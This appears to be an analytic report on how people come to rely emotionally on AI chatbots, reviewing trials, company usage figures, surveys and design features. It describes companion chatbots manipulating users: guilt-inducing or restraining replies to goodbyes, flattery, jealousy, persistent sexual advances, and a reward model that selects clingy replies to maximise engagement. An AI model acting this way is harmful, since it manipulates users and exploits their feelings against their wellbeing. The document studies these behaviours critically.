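Oddly, people assigned to personal topics became slightly less emotionally dependent than people who could talk about anything, although Shi and colleagues report that they also became more willing to discuss personal issues with an AI. Both can be true, because people can be willing to confide in a chatbot without feeling that they need it. Among heavy users, non-personal topics were associated with more dependence. Some of these people may have come to need ChatGPT for advice and decisions, so they could score as dependent on a question about needing the chatbot even if they never sought comfort from it.

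Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether that was better or worse than not using it. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time spent with other people, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both.

### Attachment without dependence

Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, did include a comparison group. This is the five-week trial whose participants Suh and colleagues questioned again a year later. In the summer of 2024, 89 people used ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day to talk about matters such as stress, health or close relationships. Another 60 used AI and the internet as they normally would.

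Agreement with the statement "I feel attached to" the chatbot rose by 61% in the first group and 28% in the second, a gap of 33 percentage points. These are percentage changes on a five-point scale, so someone who moves from 1 (strong disagreement) to 2 has risen by 100% but still doesn't feel attached. The average participant continued to disagree, though 36 of the 89 active users did feel attached by the end. The size of the gap is also very uncertain, with a plausible range of about 2 to 64 points.

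The groups hardly differed in dependence. The questionnaire covered over-reliance, excessive use, harm to other parts of life, withdrawal and loss of control. At the end, about 15% of each group had at least one of these symptoms, and the groups differed by less than one percentage point. The active users were much more likely to call AI a primary source of emotional support, but no more likely to say it had reduced their time with friends and family. In the terms used for Marta, the invented night-shift nurse, some had begun to rely on a chatbot emotionally without becoming dependent on it.

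One ChatGPT user wrote, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night", and explained that the chatbot knew things about the user that even close friends did not.

However, the instructions may have produced some of the attachment. One of the five suggested activities was to try to build a friendship or a deep emotional relationship with the AI. Someone who spent five weeks trying to do that might well report more attachment, either because it worked or because the researchers' interest in it was obvious. Chandra and colleagues also recruited rather lonely people in the hope of seeing larger effects.

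Four weeks after their trial ended, when participants were no longer being paid, Guingrich and Graziano asked them whether they had carried on. Of the 65 former Replika users who replied, 14 (22%) had used it again, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players (62%). Only six Replika users (9%) were still using it at the follow-up. This is good evidence that three weeks of assigned conversation doesn't turn most people into regular Replika users.

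This result doesn't rule out dependence in a few people. Word games are a demanding comparison for habit because so many people play them daily, but someone can play Wordle every morning without needing comfort from it. Guingrich and Graziano didn't report whether any of the six would have been upset to lose Replika. Even two or three would matter a good deal for an app with tens of millions of sign-ups, although six people are too few to estimate a reliable rate.

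### People who already had a companion

Hwang and colleagues asked 110 people who already used Replika or Character.AI to talk to the study's plain GPT-4.1 chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first, participants saw it quite differently from their own companions, but their ratings of the two began to converge from the third week. Participants' ratings of their own companions also predicted their ratings of the new chatbot.

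This suggests that within weeks, an experienced user can start relating to a new chatbot much as they do to their existing one. If a plain chatbot can come to seem much like someone's Replika after three conversations, part of what they value may be the kind of conversation rather than the particular character. But users who rate two chatbots similarly may still be unwilling to swap one for the other, and nobody in the study had to give up their own companion.

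The convergence may also have other causes. Participants answered the same long questionnaire every week and may have got into the habit of answering it the same way. Only 84 of the 110 remained by the fourth week, and those who found the new chatbot dull were probably the most likely to leave. Since everyone already had a companion, the study can't show how newcomers would respond. For them, convergence might well take longer than three weeks or never happen.

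### Why the results differ

The trials produced conflicting results partly because they compared chatbots with different alternatives and because their closest measures of emotional reliance have little in common.

| Trial | What people did | Compared with | Nearest measure of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Talked to a warm chatbot | A cold version of it | Sadness when conversations ended |
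| Fang and colleagues | Used ChatGPT by voice or on set topics | Text or a free choice of topic | Distress at separation and feeling of need |
| Chandra and colleagues | Talked to an assistant about feelings | Using AI as usual | Attachment, and symptoms of dependence |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Chatted with Replika | Word games | Carrying on after the study |

Marta would probably score high on Kirk and colleagues' question about sadness and low on most of Chandra and colleagues' symptoms of dependence. Attachment can therefore rise in one trial while dependence stays flat in another, and both results can be correct. Someone can also be sad on the last day of a study and still not bother to open the app a month later.

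Two studies seem to conflict over emotional topics mostly because they made different comparisons. Kirk and colleagues found that people relied more on a chatbot when they talked about their lives, while Fang and colleagues found slightly less dependence. Kirk and colleagues compared personal talk with policy debates, and part of their reliance measure asked whether people had acted on the chatbot's advice. People who had spent the week debating British policy had little advice to act on. Fang and colleagues compared personal talk with a free choice of subject, which could itself be personal. Their personal group also had to answer a set question each day, such as what they were most grateful for, which is quite different from turning to a chatbot because something has gone wrong.

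Guingrich and Graziano's study was also small. It had fewer than 80 people in each group at the end, enough to detect a large effect on loneliness but not a small one. A difference like the six points of extra sadness in Kirk and colleagues' trial could easily go undetected in groups that size. Averages can also hide differences between people. Guingrich and Graziano found that participants who most wanted company on the first day attributed more human qualities to Replika, and that those who did so reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly good ones. Loneliness on the first day did not predict this anthropomorphism.

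All of these trials probably understate what happens to the people who get most attached. Participants talked for a few minutes a day because they were paid to, and both Chandra's and Guingrich's teams asked them not to reveal identifying details, which may have discouraged the kind of disclosure that builds closeness. If distress triggers attachment, a month is also a short time to observe it, because few people lose a partner or a parent in any given month. People who turn to a chatbot after such a loss are unlikely to be in a trial at the time.

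## How many casual users come to rely on a chatbot emotionally?

Nobody seems to have published the share of new users who come to rely on a chatbot emotionally. To measure it, researchers would have to count everyone who installed an app in a given month, including people who deleted it the next day, and find out much later how many would miss it. The trials that followed people from their first conversations come closest, but their participants talked to a chatbot because researchers paid them to. Companies and pollsters have published shares of messages, conversations, weekly users, paying users and adults. These give some idea of the scale but are easy to confuse.

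### What OpenAI has counted

The most detailed analysis of a company's own records is *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use. They labelled anyone who ranked in the top 1,000 for voice messages on any one day a "power user" and tracked that person from then on. A language model checked each conversation for signs such as affectionate language or requests for support, so no human had to read it.

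About 6,000 of these power users spoke mostly English. The typical power user showed most of the signs in fewer than 1% of conversations or not at all. Only the top tenth showed a sign regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations.

The researchers ranked power users separately for each sign of emotional reliance, so the tenth who used the most affectionate language were not necessarily the tenth who most often asked for support. Any ranking also has a top tenth, however many people are attached, so these rankings don't show that a tenth of power users rely on ChatGPT emotionally. And the power users were themselves an extreme group, at a time when more than 400 million people used ChatGPT each week.

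Phang and colleagues also checked whether individual power users showed more signs of emotional use over time. Most showed about the same or fewer, while a small group showed more. This is the closest the published logs come to showing a change in use as it happens, but these people were already among the heaviest users when the tracking began. Some decline was also likely, because people joined the group on a day of unusually heavy use. A man who talks to ChatGPT for six hours after a breakup will probably use it less in later weeks. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives had caused the changes.

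In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave an estimate for all users. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025). (The 0.15% in that headline is a separate estimate that happens to be the same.) The number of people with signs of attachment was therefore at least

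800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 a week.

The percentage is small, but it amounts to 1.2 million people. OpenAI was looking for signs of exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. That is closer to emotional dependence, so the figure doesn't show how many people relied on ChatGPT emotionally. Marta, the invented nurse who talks to Replika around her night shifts, still sees her friends and sleeps well, so she shouldn't count under that definition even if she used ChatGPT the same way.

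OpenAI also warns that it has to tolerate some false alarms for its software to find enough of the real cases. When attachment is this rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose that 1,000 in every million users are attached, and that the software finds 800 of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other people. It would flag about 1,800 people, or 0.18%, and more than half of them would not be attached. These error rates are invented, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the real ones. The software can also miss people who depend on ChatGPT but never type anything that reveals it.

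The estimate also covers only one week. The yearly total is still about 1.2 million if the same people show signs of attachment every week, but it could be several times higher if many of them are different people each time. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer estimate. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) put the number of people using ChatGPT at more than 1 billion. At the same 0.15% rate, that would be about 1.5 million people, but the rate may be different now because both the users and the chatbot have changed.

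### Anthropic and Replika

For *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), Anthropic used an automated tool to sort about 4.5 million conversations with Claude. It classed 2.9% as "affective", meaning that the person had an emotional or psychological need, such as relationship advice, coaching, counselling or company. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Some longer conversations that began as counselling or coaching turned into companionship, but Anthropic didn't report how often. Users of other assistants describe a similar drift.

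The researchers did not analyse individual users or follow anyone over time, which they acknowledge made emotional dependency hard to study. The 2.9% could come from a few people who confided in Claude every night or from many who did so once.

A newer, higher figure from Anthropic doesn't show an increase, because it measures something different. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of conversations from March and April 2026 were requests for guidance on what to do in one's personal life. Nearly two-thirds of these were about health, careers and money. Someone who asked whether to accept a job offer would count, even if they felt calm about it. Relationships accounted for 12% of the requests, or about 0.7% of all conversations.

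According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people ask for more emotional support and write fewer business letters. The share of emotional conversations can therefore rise on a Saturday simply because people aren't working.

The public figures for Replika are rougher. Press accounts say that a quarter of users pay and that 60% of those who pay describe the relationship as romantic. If so, at least 15% of all users have a romantic relationship with their chatbot. "Users" here probably means people who were using the app at the time, not all 40 million who have signed up, since that would imply 10 million subscribers, 6 million of them in a romantic relationship, which is hard to believe. Luka, the company behind Replika, doesn't seem to have published a recent count of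 active users.

Luka has also said that explicit chats made up only 5% of conversations when it withdrew them in February 2023. This is consistent with the 60%, because someone who thinks of Replika as her husband may mostly talk to it about everyday things. A romantic label also doesn't show that someone relies on the chatbot, since some people choose that setting for fun.

### Emotional use among adults in general

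Surveys of the public avoid some of these problems, because they count people and include those who don't use chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted in February 2026. About half used chatbots. One in ten adults used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026), which draws on the same survey. So roughly a fifth of chatbot users had used one for support. Among all adults under 30, the share who had done so was about twice the national average, according to *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

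The British figures are higher. Of the participants in a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, 33% had turned to AI for company, socialising or emotional support in the previous 12 months. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which took part in the trial, published the same numbers in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so the two publications are not independent. Enock and Margetts found in *Large Language Models in the UK* that 31% of regular users had used a chatbot for personal and emotional support.

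| Survey | Who was in the total | What they had used AI for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Companionship | 4% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adults who use the internet | Any of seven personal purposes, including entertainment | 27% |
| Enock and Margetts | Regular UK users | Personal and emotional support, including help with decisions | 31% |
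| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults who joined a chatbot trial | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support | 33% |

The surveys in the table asked different questions of different groups, so they don't show that British people are three times as likely as Americans to seek comfort from a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues asked about a wider range of uses than Pew did. Everyone in their sample had volunteered to talk to a chatbot for a month, which probably attracted people who already liked AI. Enock and Margetts left out people who rarely or never use chatbots, which raised their percentage.

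The American figures of 4% and 27% differ even more, although the surveys were only three months apart. Entertainment alone was enough to count towards the 27%, so many of those people would presumably have answered no to Pew's question about companionship.

Few people in the British sample had used a product made for companionship. Kirk and colleagues give the share as 5%, but AISI explains that this is 5% of those who had used AI for emotional or social purposes, which is under 2% of the whole sample. By contrast, Verasight found that 35% of Americans had tried a companion app. Verasight's survey would count someone who had tried Character.AI once for fun, but the British one might not.

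All of these surveys measure use, and most would count someone who once asked ChatGPT how to get through a funeral. The British question about frequency comes a little closer to measuring reliance. About one in eight of those who had used AI for emotional or social purposes did so every day. But daily users may simply enjoy chatting, and people can rely on something they use only once a week.

### Messages, conversations, users and installers

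A hypothetical companion app shows how much these percentages can differ. Suppose 1,000 people install it in January and 50 of them become attached. In June, 200 of the 1,000 still use it every week, including all 50 who became attached. In one week, each attached person has ten conversations, four of them for comfort, and each of the other 150 has four conversations, none for comfort.

| What a company might report | Calculation | Result |
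|---|---|---|
| Installers who became attached | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| Weekly users who are attached | 50 of 200 | 25% |
| Conversations for comfort | 200 of 1,100 | 18% |

All the percentages in the table are correct and describe the same group of people. If a journalist reported that "a quarter of users" were attached, that would be the rate among people who kept using the app, which is five times the risk for someone about to install it.

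For a general-purpose assistant, the share of conversations that are emotional can understate how many people rely on it emotionally. A programmer might ask Claude 95 questions about code in a month and have five conversations about her divorce. Only 5% of her conversations would be emotional, but she might have relied on those five to cope. As people use assistants for more work, this percentage could fall while the number of people who rely on them emotionally rises.

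Estimates of how many people use chatbots for companionship can vary widely with the method of measurement, even within one study. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users and found that 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, while 51% described their chatbot as something like a friend. Among those who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship.

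### Why most attached users can have started out curious

Interviews with attached users often include people who started out of curiosity, but we can learn little from them about how risky it is to start that way. Suppose that 40 of the 50 attached people in the invented example had installed the app out of curiosity, and so had 760 of the other 950. That is 80% of each group, so the curious users would be no more likely than the rest to become attached.

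| Reason for installing | Became attached | Did not | Rate of attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 40 | 760 | 40 of 800, or 5% |
| Anything else | 10 | 190 | 10 of 200, or 5% |

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 800 start out of curiosity, and 5% become attached whatever their starting motive. A researcher who interviewed all 50 attached users would find that 80% had started out of curiosity. Curiosity is a common route to attachment in this group, but it doesn't make attachment more likely, since 80% of the users who didn't become attached had also started out of curiosity.

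The general formula is

rate among the curious = (share of attached people who were curious × overall rate of attachment) ÷ share of all installers who were curious.

Here that is (0.80 × 0.05) ÷ 0.80 = 0.05. Interviews with attached people can supply only the first of the three numbers. If the other two are unknown, the same interviews fit very different situations:

| Curious people among the 950 who did not become attached | Rate among the curious | Rate among everyone else |
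|---|---|---|
| 475 (50%) | 7.8% | 2.1% |
| 760 (80%) | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 855 (90%) | 4.5% | 9.5% |

Curious people are at greater risk than everyone else in the top row, and at less than half the risk in the bottom row. The bottom row seems at least as likely as the others, because many people who try an app once and leave probably only wanted to see what it was like.

Many studies of companion chatbots have this selection effect by design. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) required participants to have had a close romantic or platonic relationship with a chatbot for at least two months. *If I Can See You* (2026) recruited through Reddit and accepted only people who had used a companion for at least a month and still interacted closely with it. Those rules make sense for studying what such relationships are like, but they exclude nearly everyone needed to calculate what share of users come to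 rely on a chatbot emotionally. The Reddit figures on unplanned relationships have the same problem, because people who used ChatGPT for work and never fell in love with it had no reason to join the community.

Many people who become attached start out of curiosity, and this matters even if curiosity adds no risk. In the example, a warning shown only to people who said they came for comfort or company would miss at least 40 of the 50 who became attached.

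### What a company could publish

Luka, which makes Replika, could answer much of the question by following everyone who installs the app in a particular month. It already has new users' email addresses, and it could ask in its setup questionnaire why they installed the app. After one, three, six and twelve months, it could ask all of them whether they turn to Replika for comfort, whether they would miss it, and whether they have trouble controlling their use. It would have to include people who had deleted the app, and report how many didn't reply.

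Measuring how many casual users come to rely on a chatbot emotionally would take both usage logs and surveys. Surveys are needed because ten minutes a day can mean reliance for one person and idle habit for another, and logs are needed because people may misremember how their use changed. OpenAI or Anthropic could use both to study an assistant's users, starting with those whose early conversations were all practical.

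Outsiders can't easily measure how many casual users come to rely on a chatbot emotionally. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI* (Guo), the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says of the companies' reports, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." She and her colleagues have pooled 24,521 conversations that about 5,000 users agreed to share. That is about five per person, too few to follow most users from first trying a chatbot to using it habitually.

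Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups used samples of about 250,000 conversations each to study their own questions and were free to publish unwelcome results. The researchers received only aggregate results, and the appendix explains that each study drew a new random sample. Nobody can therefore link a person's conversations across studies, which helps protect privacy but also prevents researchers from seeing whether someone who first asked about spreadsheets later asked for comfort.

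The study wouldn't have to be enormous. If 5,000 new users took part and 1,000 of them had come for something other than curiosity, an attachment rate of 5% among those 1,000 would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it from the 9.5% in the example.

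## Which design features encourage reliance?

Warmth is the design feature with the best evidence behind it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who talked to a warm chatbot were sadder when the conversations ended than people who talked to a cold one. For memory, avatars, daily rewards and most other features, the evidence comes mainly from users' own accounts. The features may also have different effects. A notification can bring someone back to an app without making them feel closer to the chatbot, and a subscription can make leaving harder for someone who was already attached.

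### Constant availability and acceptance

A chatbot can reply within seconds at any hour, while a friend has to be awake, free and willing to listen. Someone who feels awful at two in the morning can therefore get comfort before the feeling passes on its own. If that happens often, they may start opening the app whenever they feel bad.

In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about chatbots that a language model had judged likely to come from teenagers. One user, in the researchers' paraphrase, liked getting support without waiting for permission or an appointment. Another found that the chatbot gave them most of what they wanted, which made it harder for real people to meet their expectations. If friends start to seem slow and disappointing by comparison, reliance could turn into dependence.

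Chatbots also tend to accept whatever users say and sometimes flatter them for it. In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues describe a woman who told her AI boyfriend that she gave up on things easily. The chatbot recast this as "taking responsibility for yourself", and she came to see it as a strength, though a good friend might have disagreed.

Accounts like these are common and fairly consistent, but none of the month-long trials limited the hours when some participants could use the chatbot, so they can't show how much reliance would fall if it were unavailable at night. The evidence on acceptance is slightly better because the warmer versions in Kirk and colleagues' trial were also more sycophantic, but the trial couldn't separate the effects of warmth and flattery.

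### Does being remembered make people attached?

Many users say that memory makes a chatbot feel like a companion. It lets the chatbot ask on Friday about an operation the user mentioned on Monday, and Namvarpour and colleagues argue that this gives the relationship a shared past. Some users in their study kept reminding a character of things it had forgotten, which suggests that they cared a good deal about memory.

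A chatbot's memory may not be a major cause of attachment. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, giving the chatbot access to summaries of earlier chats made little difference to most results. Nikolajczyk and colleagues' interviews are consistent with this, since Replika users noticed its poor memory but mostly got close to it anyway.

The trial doesn't rule out a larger effect over a longer period, because after a month of short chats the chatbot had little history to recall. The trial also compared having memory with never having had it, so it didn't test the effect of losing it. A woman who has talked to Replika about her daughter for a year may be hurt if it asks whether she has children. Memory may therefore do less to start a bond than to make an existing one hard to replace. Users' praise for memory fits this, because people who are already attached have the most reason to care whether the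 chatbot remembers them.

### A face, a voice and a role

People often value things more when they have put work into them, so spending an evening on a character's hair and backstory might make the character harder to delete. Users also choose the character's role, and someone who selects "Romantic Partner" out of curiosity will get different messages from someone who keeps Replika as a friend.

In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 8,207 interactions that people described in seven Reddit communities and identified ten roles that chatbots played, such as soulmate, coach and guardian. They then looked for signs of behavioural addiction in the posts. Chatbots acting as romantic partners were associated with using the chatbot to manage one's mood (38%) and with strong attachment (15%). Coaches and guardians were more strongly associated with disruption to daily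 life (25% and 19%).

These results are a reason not to assume that only romantic personas cause trouble, but they don't show that a coach persona is more dangerous than a boyfriend persona. People who want a coach may already be struggling with work or relationships, and may be more likely to write about those problems. The researchers also inferred the signs of addiction from posts instead of asking the people who wrote them.

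Voice is the only feature in this group that the trials described so far tested by random assignment. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who spoke to ChatGPT were, if anything, slightly less dependent than people who typed for the same length of time. None of the trials compared the same chatbot with and without an avatar, so the claim that avatars encourage reliance rests mostly on plausibility.

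### Simulated feelings and needs

A chatbot can generate "I missed you" as easily as any other text, but to a casual user the message suggests that someone is waiting, and ignoring it can feel rude. One interviewee told Hiniker and colleagues that her companion would produce lines like "Don't abandon me" in the middle of a cheerful conversation. She sometimes pressed the button for a different reply, then felt bad, as if she had ignored what the chatbot had told her.

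General-purpose assistants can also generate apparent affection. A woman who used Claude for various tasks asked it for an essay, and it added an acknowledgements section thanking "my human romantic partner". She took this as a confession of love and asked Claude about it, and they began a romantic relationship. This is an unusually clear case of a chatbot's reply, rather than the user's disclosure, moving the conversation from a task to a relationship.

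There is good evidence that a chatbot's simulated needs make some people feel guilty. Namvarpour and colleagues found a user who felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, although the user knew it wasn't real. Years earlier, Laestadius and colleagues had described Replika users with the same sense of responsibility. These examples come from interviews and Reddit posts, so how often this happens is unclear. Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbot combined emotional language with jokes and personal questions, so their trial can't show what effect a plea not to leave would have by itself.

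### Unprompted messages and follow-up questions

An unprompted check-in from Replika gives the user a reason to return on a day they might have forgotten about the app. A question about yesterday's bad meeting is harder to ignore than an ordinary notification. Check-ins could also help someone who finds it hard to start a conversation.

Follow-up questions similarly encourage people to continue a conversation. Hiniker and colleagues, whose material included complete ChatGPT histories from 85 teenagers and young adults, noticed that general-purpose assistants commonly praise a request, answer it, and then offer something more. If someone asks how to cook potatoes, the chatbot may offer more potato recipes.

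Persistent questions can also put people off. In Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, 22 adults spent a month talking to a chatbot called Day, which had a hidden goal for each conversation. When Day kept asking for more about how something had made them feel, some participants felt "pushed". If a chatbot asks too many questions, casual users may therefore stop using it before they come to rely on it. None of the larger trials varied whether the chatbot sent the first message, so the effect of such check-ins on reliance is mostly a guess.

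### Levels, rewards and gifts

Replika's coins and quests probably make people open the app more often, as regular rewards do in mobile games. But they provide little comfort by themselves, and someone could collect coins every morning without caring about the chatbot.

In-app purchases may encourage reliance more when the chatbot seems to want them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, give the example of a user who told Replika that there weren't enough coins for a necklace. Replika replied that it wanted one, and the user promised to try, adding a crying face. The exchange turned what would be a cosmetic upgrade in a game into a present the chatbot had asked for.

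Spending money on virtual clothes for a Replika could also make it harder to leave, because users who delete the app would lose what they bought. But I know of no reason to think that many people stay for this reason, and the people who buy the most gifts were probably the most attached beforehand.

### Romance behind a paywall

Replika charges for romance but not for friendship, so a casual user can grow fond of a character before deciding whether to pay for a closer relationship. Demand for romance seems high. In a study by De Freitas, about half of Replika users had a romantic relationship with their chatbot, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

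The line between a free and a paid relationship with a chatbot hasn't always been clear. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that users who thought of Replika as just a friend, including some under 18, complained of persistent sexual advances. On other companion apps, free messages can run out at an emotional moment. One person interviewed by Hiniker and colleagues said that arguments with a chatbot used up the free messages quickly, "and then you have to pay".

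Charging for romantic features gives a company a reason to encourage romantic feelings. That doesn't mean the paywall causes them, because people who already want a romantic chatbot are the most likely to subscribe. Luka, which makes Replika, could test this by randomly giving some new users free access to romantic features and comparing their attachment with other new users' after six months.

### One day with Replika

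Daniel, a hypothetical user, installed Replika two weeks ago after a colleague mentioned it. One morning his Replika, Ava, sends him a message asking how he slept. He logs in to answer and receives a few coins for doing so. At lunch he mentions that he is nervous about a presentation that afternoon, and the app saves this as a memory.

At six, Daniel's companion chatbot, Ava, asks how his presentation went. It went badly, and he hasn't told anyone, so he tells Ava and gets a sympathetic reply. He feels a bit better and spends his in-app coins on a jacket for the avatar. Later he flirts with Ava, receives a blurred picture and an offer to subscribe, and declines. At eleven he types that he is going to bed. Ava replies, "You're leaving already?", and he stays for a few more minutes because leaving seems impolite.

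Daniel turned to Replika for comfort only once, at six o'clock. The check-in got him to open the app that morning, and the saved memory produced the question that led him to confide in it. The coins, the picture and the awkward goodbye mostly kept him in the app longer. If the presentation had gone well, the same features might have led to half an hour of idle chat. He doesn't rely on Replika yet, but he could if he starts opening it whenever work goes badly.

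### When the user says goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) collected many messages like Ava's last one from real apps for *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and farewells were more common after longer conversations. A company could therefore detect when its more engaged users are about to leave.

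The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a chatbot and say goodbye. They repeated this 200 times for each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
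| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

Excluding Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, the apps responded to an average of 37.4% of goodbyes with replies the researchers classed as manipulative. The researchers created a new Replika profile for every conversation, so somebody trying the app for the first time could get such a reply within minutes. It is debatable whether all of these replies are manipulative, because the most common kind suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which an affectionate friend might also do.

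De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these replies work by having 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave each person one of six randomly assigned replies, five taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. The table shows the results and how common each tactic was in the apps.

| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | From the reply in the experiment | Average time before leaving | Average further messages |
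|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | | "Goodbye and take care" | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Leaving too soon | 34% | "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | 21% | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
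| Physical restraint | 13% | "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.59 |

Every tactic the experiment tested kept people in the chat longer than a polite goodbye did. It didn't test ignoring the goodbye, which happened in 3% of the apps' replies. The often-quoted figure of 14 times more engagement refers to the number of messages after the "one more thing" reply. The same reply increased the time people stayed about sixfold, but they still left after less than two minutes on average.

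People kept chatting after saying goodbye for reasons other than enjoyment. Participants' ratings suggested that the chatbot's "one more thing" reply worked by making them curious, while other tactics produced angry or corrective messages. In a sample of 250 conversations that had continued, three-quarters of people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% responded politely. One person offered to talk again after eight o'clock, even though the chatbot, Jessie, had just "grabbed" them by the arm.

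Guilt did not explain the results, but participants had chatted with Jessie for only 15 minutes. Someone who has confided in Replika for a year might react differently to "I need you". In a further experiment, the curiosity tactic worked equally well after five and 15 minutes of conversation, but those durations are too similar to show whether a much longer relationship would change people's reactions.

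The tactics could also drive users away. When another 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, physical restraint scored 74 out of 100, compared with 46 for a neutral goodbye. The "one more thing" reply, which prolonged conversations most, scored 43 and seemed to annoy people least. Recognising the tactic may help people resist it, since *The Prompt*, a 2026 research summary from the HBS AI Institute, reports that people were less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity when they perceived an intent to manipulate them.

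These experiments are strong evidence that a chatbot's reply can keep someone chatting longer, but much weaker evidence about reliance, because nobody measured whether participants wanted to return the next day or would have missed Jessie.

### Harmful behaviour in Replika conversations

Zhang, Li and colleagues studied a much wider range of behaviour, using 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 people had posted in Replika's main Reddit community between 2017 and 2023. Researchers read 2,000 of the excerpts to define 13 types of harmful behaviour in six categories, and GPT-4o classified the rest.

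| Category | Share of harmful excerpts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Continuing sexual advances after a refusal |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Changing the subject when a user's daughter had been bullied |
| False or misleading information | 18.7% | Claiming not to feel like an AI any more |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Calling the user a failure |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Offering to help a user drink too much |
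| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Implying that it had been watching the user |

The researchers also classified the chatbot's role by who started the behaviour and how directly the chatbot took part. For example, a chatbot that insults someone unprovoked is a "perpetrator", while one that encourages a user's own harmful plan is an "enabler".

Most of these behaviours would probably drive a casual user away. Control and manipulation, both forms of relational transgression, are the most relevant to reliance. When one user asked whether to leave work early, Replika said yes, "because you want to spend more time with me". Other replies expressed jealousy of people in the user's life or encouraged the user to buy something. Control and manipulation appeared in about 1,000 excerpts, or just under 3% of the collection.

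Harmful content appeared in 29% of the excerpts, but this isn't the rate in ordinary conversations, because people tend to post screenshots that are funny, touching or shocking. The human readers found harm in only 23% of their random sample, so GPT-4o may have overcounted. The excerpts also end in March 2023, so they are a poor guide to how Replika behaves now.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of selected screenshots by using donated chat histories. It analysed 114 histories from 110 adults who used Replika or Character.AI, leaving out those that were purely role-play. At least one sign of emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support, appeared in 63.2% of the histories, and observable harm to the user or their relationships appeared in 10.5%. Some histories ran to thousands of messages, so one sign is a low threshold, and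 only 9.8% of users' messages contained any. The results support treating reliance and harm separately, but they don't show which features produced either.

### How training can favour clinginess

A chatbot trained to keep people talking can start making them feel guilty, even if nobody programmed it to do so. Chai Research, which makes the Chai app, published an unusually detailed account of such training in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The company's researchers started with GPT-J, an open language model, and trained it further on novels and other literature.

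They then trained a smaller model, called a reward model, on records of millions of chatbot replies. It learned to predict whether the user would write again, based on a reply and the conversation before it. In the live app, GPT-J generated four possible replies to each message, and the software sent the one with the highest score from the reward model.

Suppose a user types "I'm off to bed". With invented numbers, the scores might look like this:

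| Possible reply | Predicted chance that the user writes again |
|---|---|
| "Good night!" | 10% |
| "Sleep well, and good luck tomorrow." | 15% |
| "Are you upset with me?" | 45% |
| "Before you go, can I tell you something?" | 70% |

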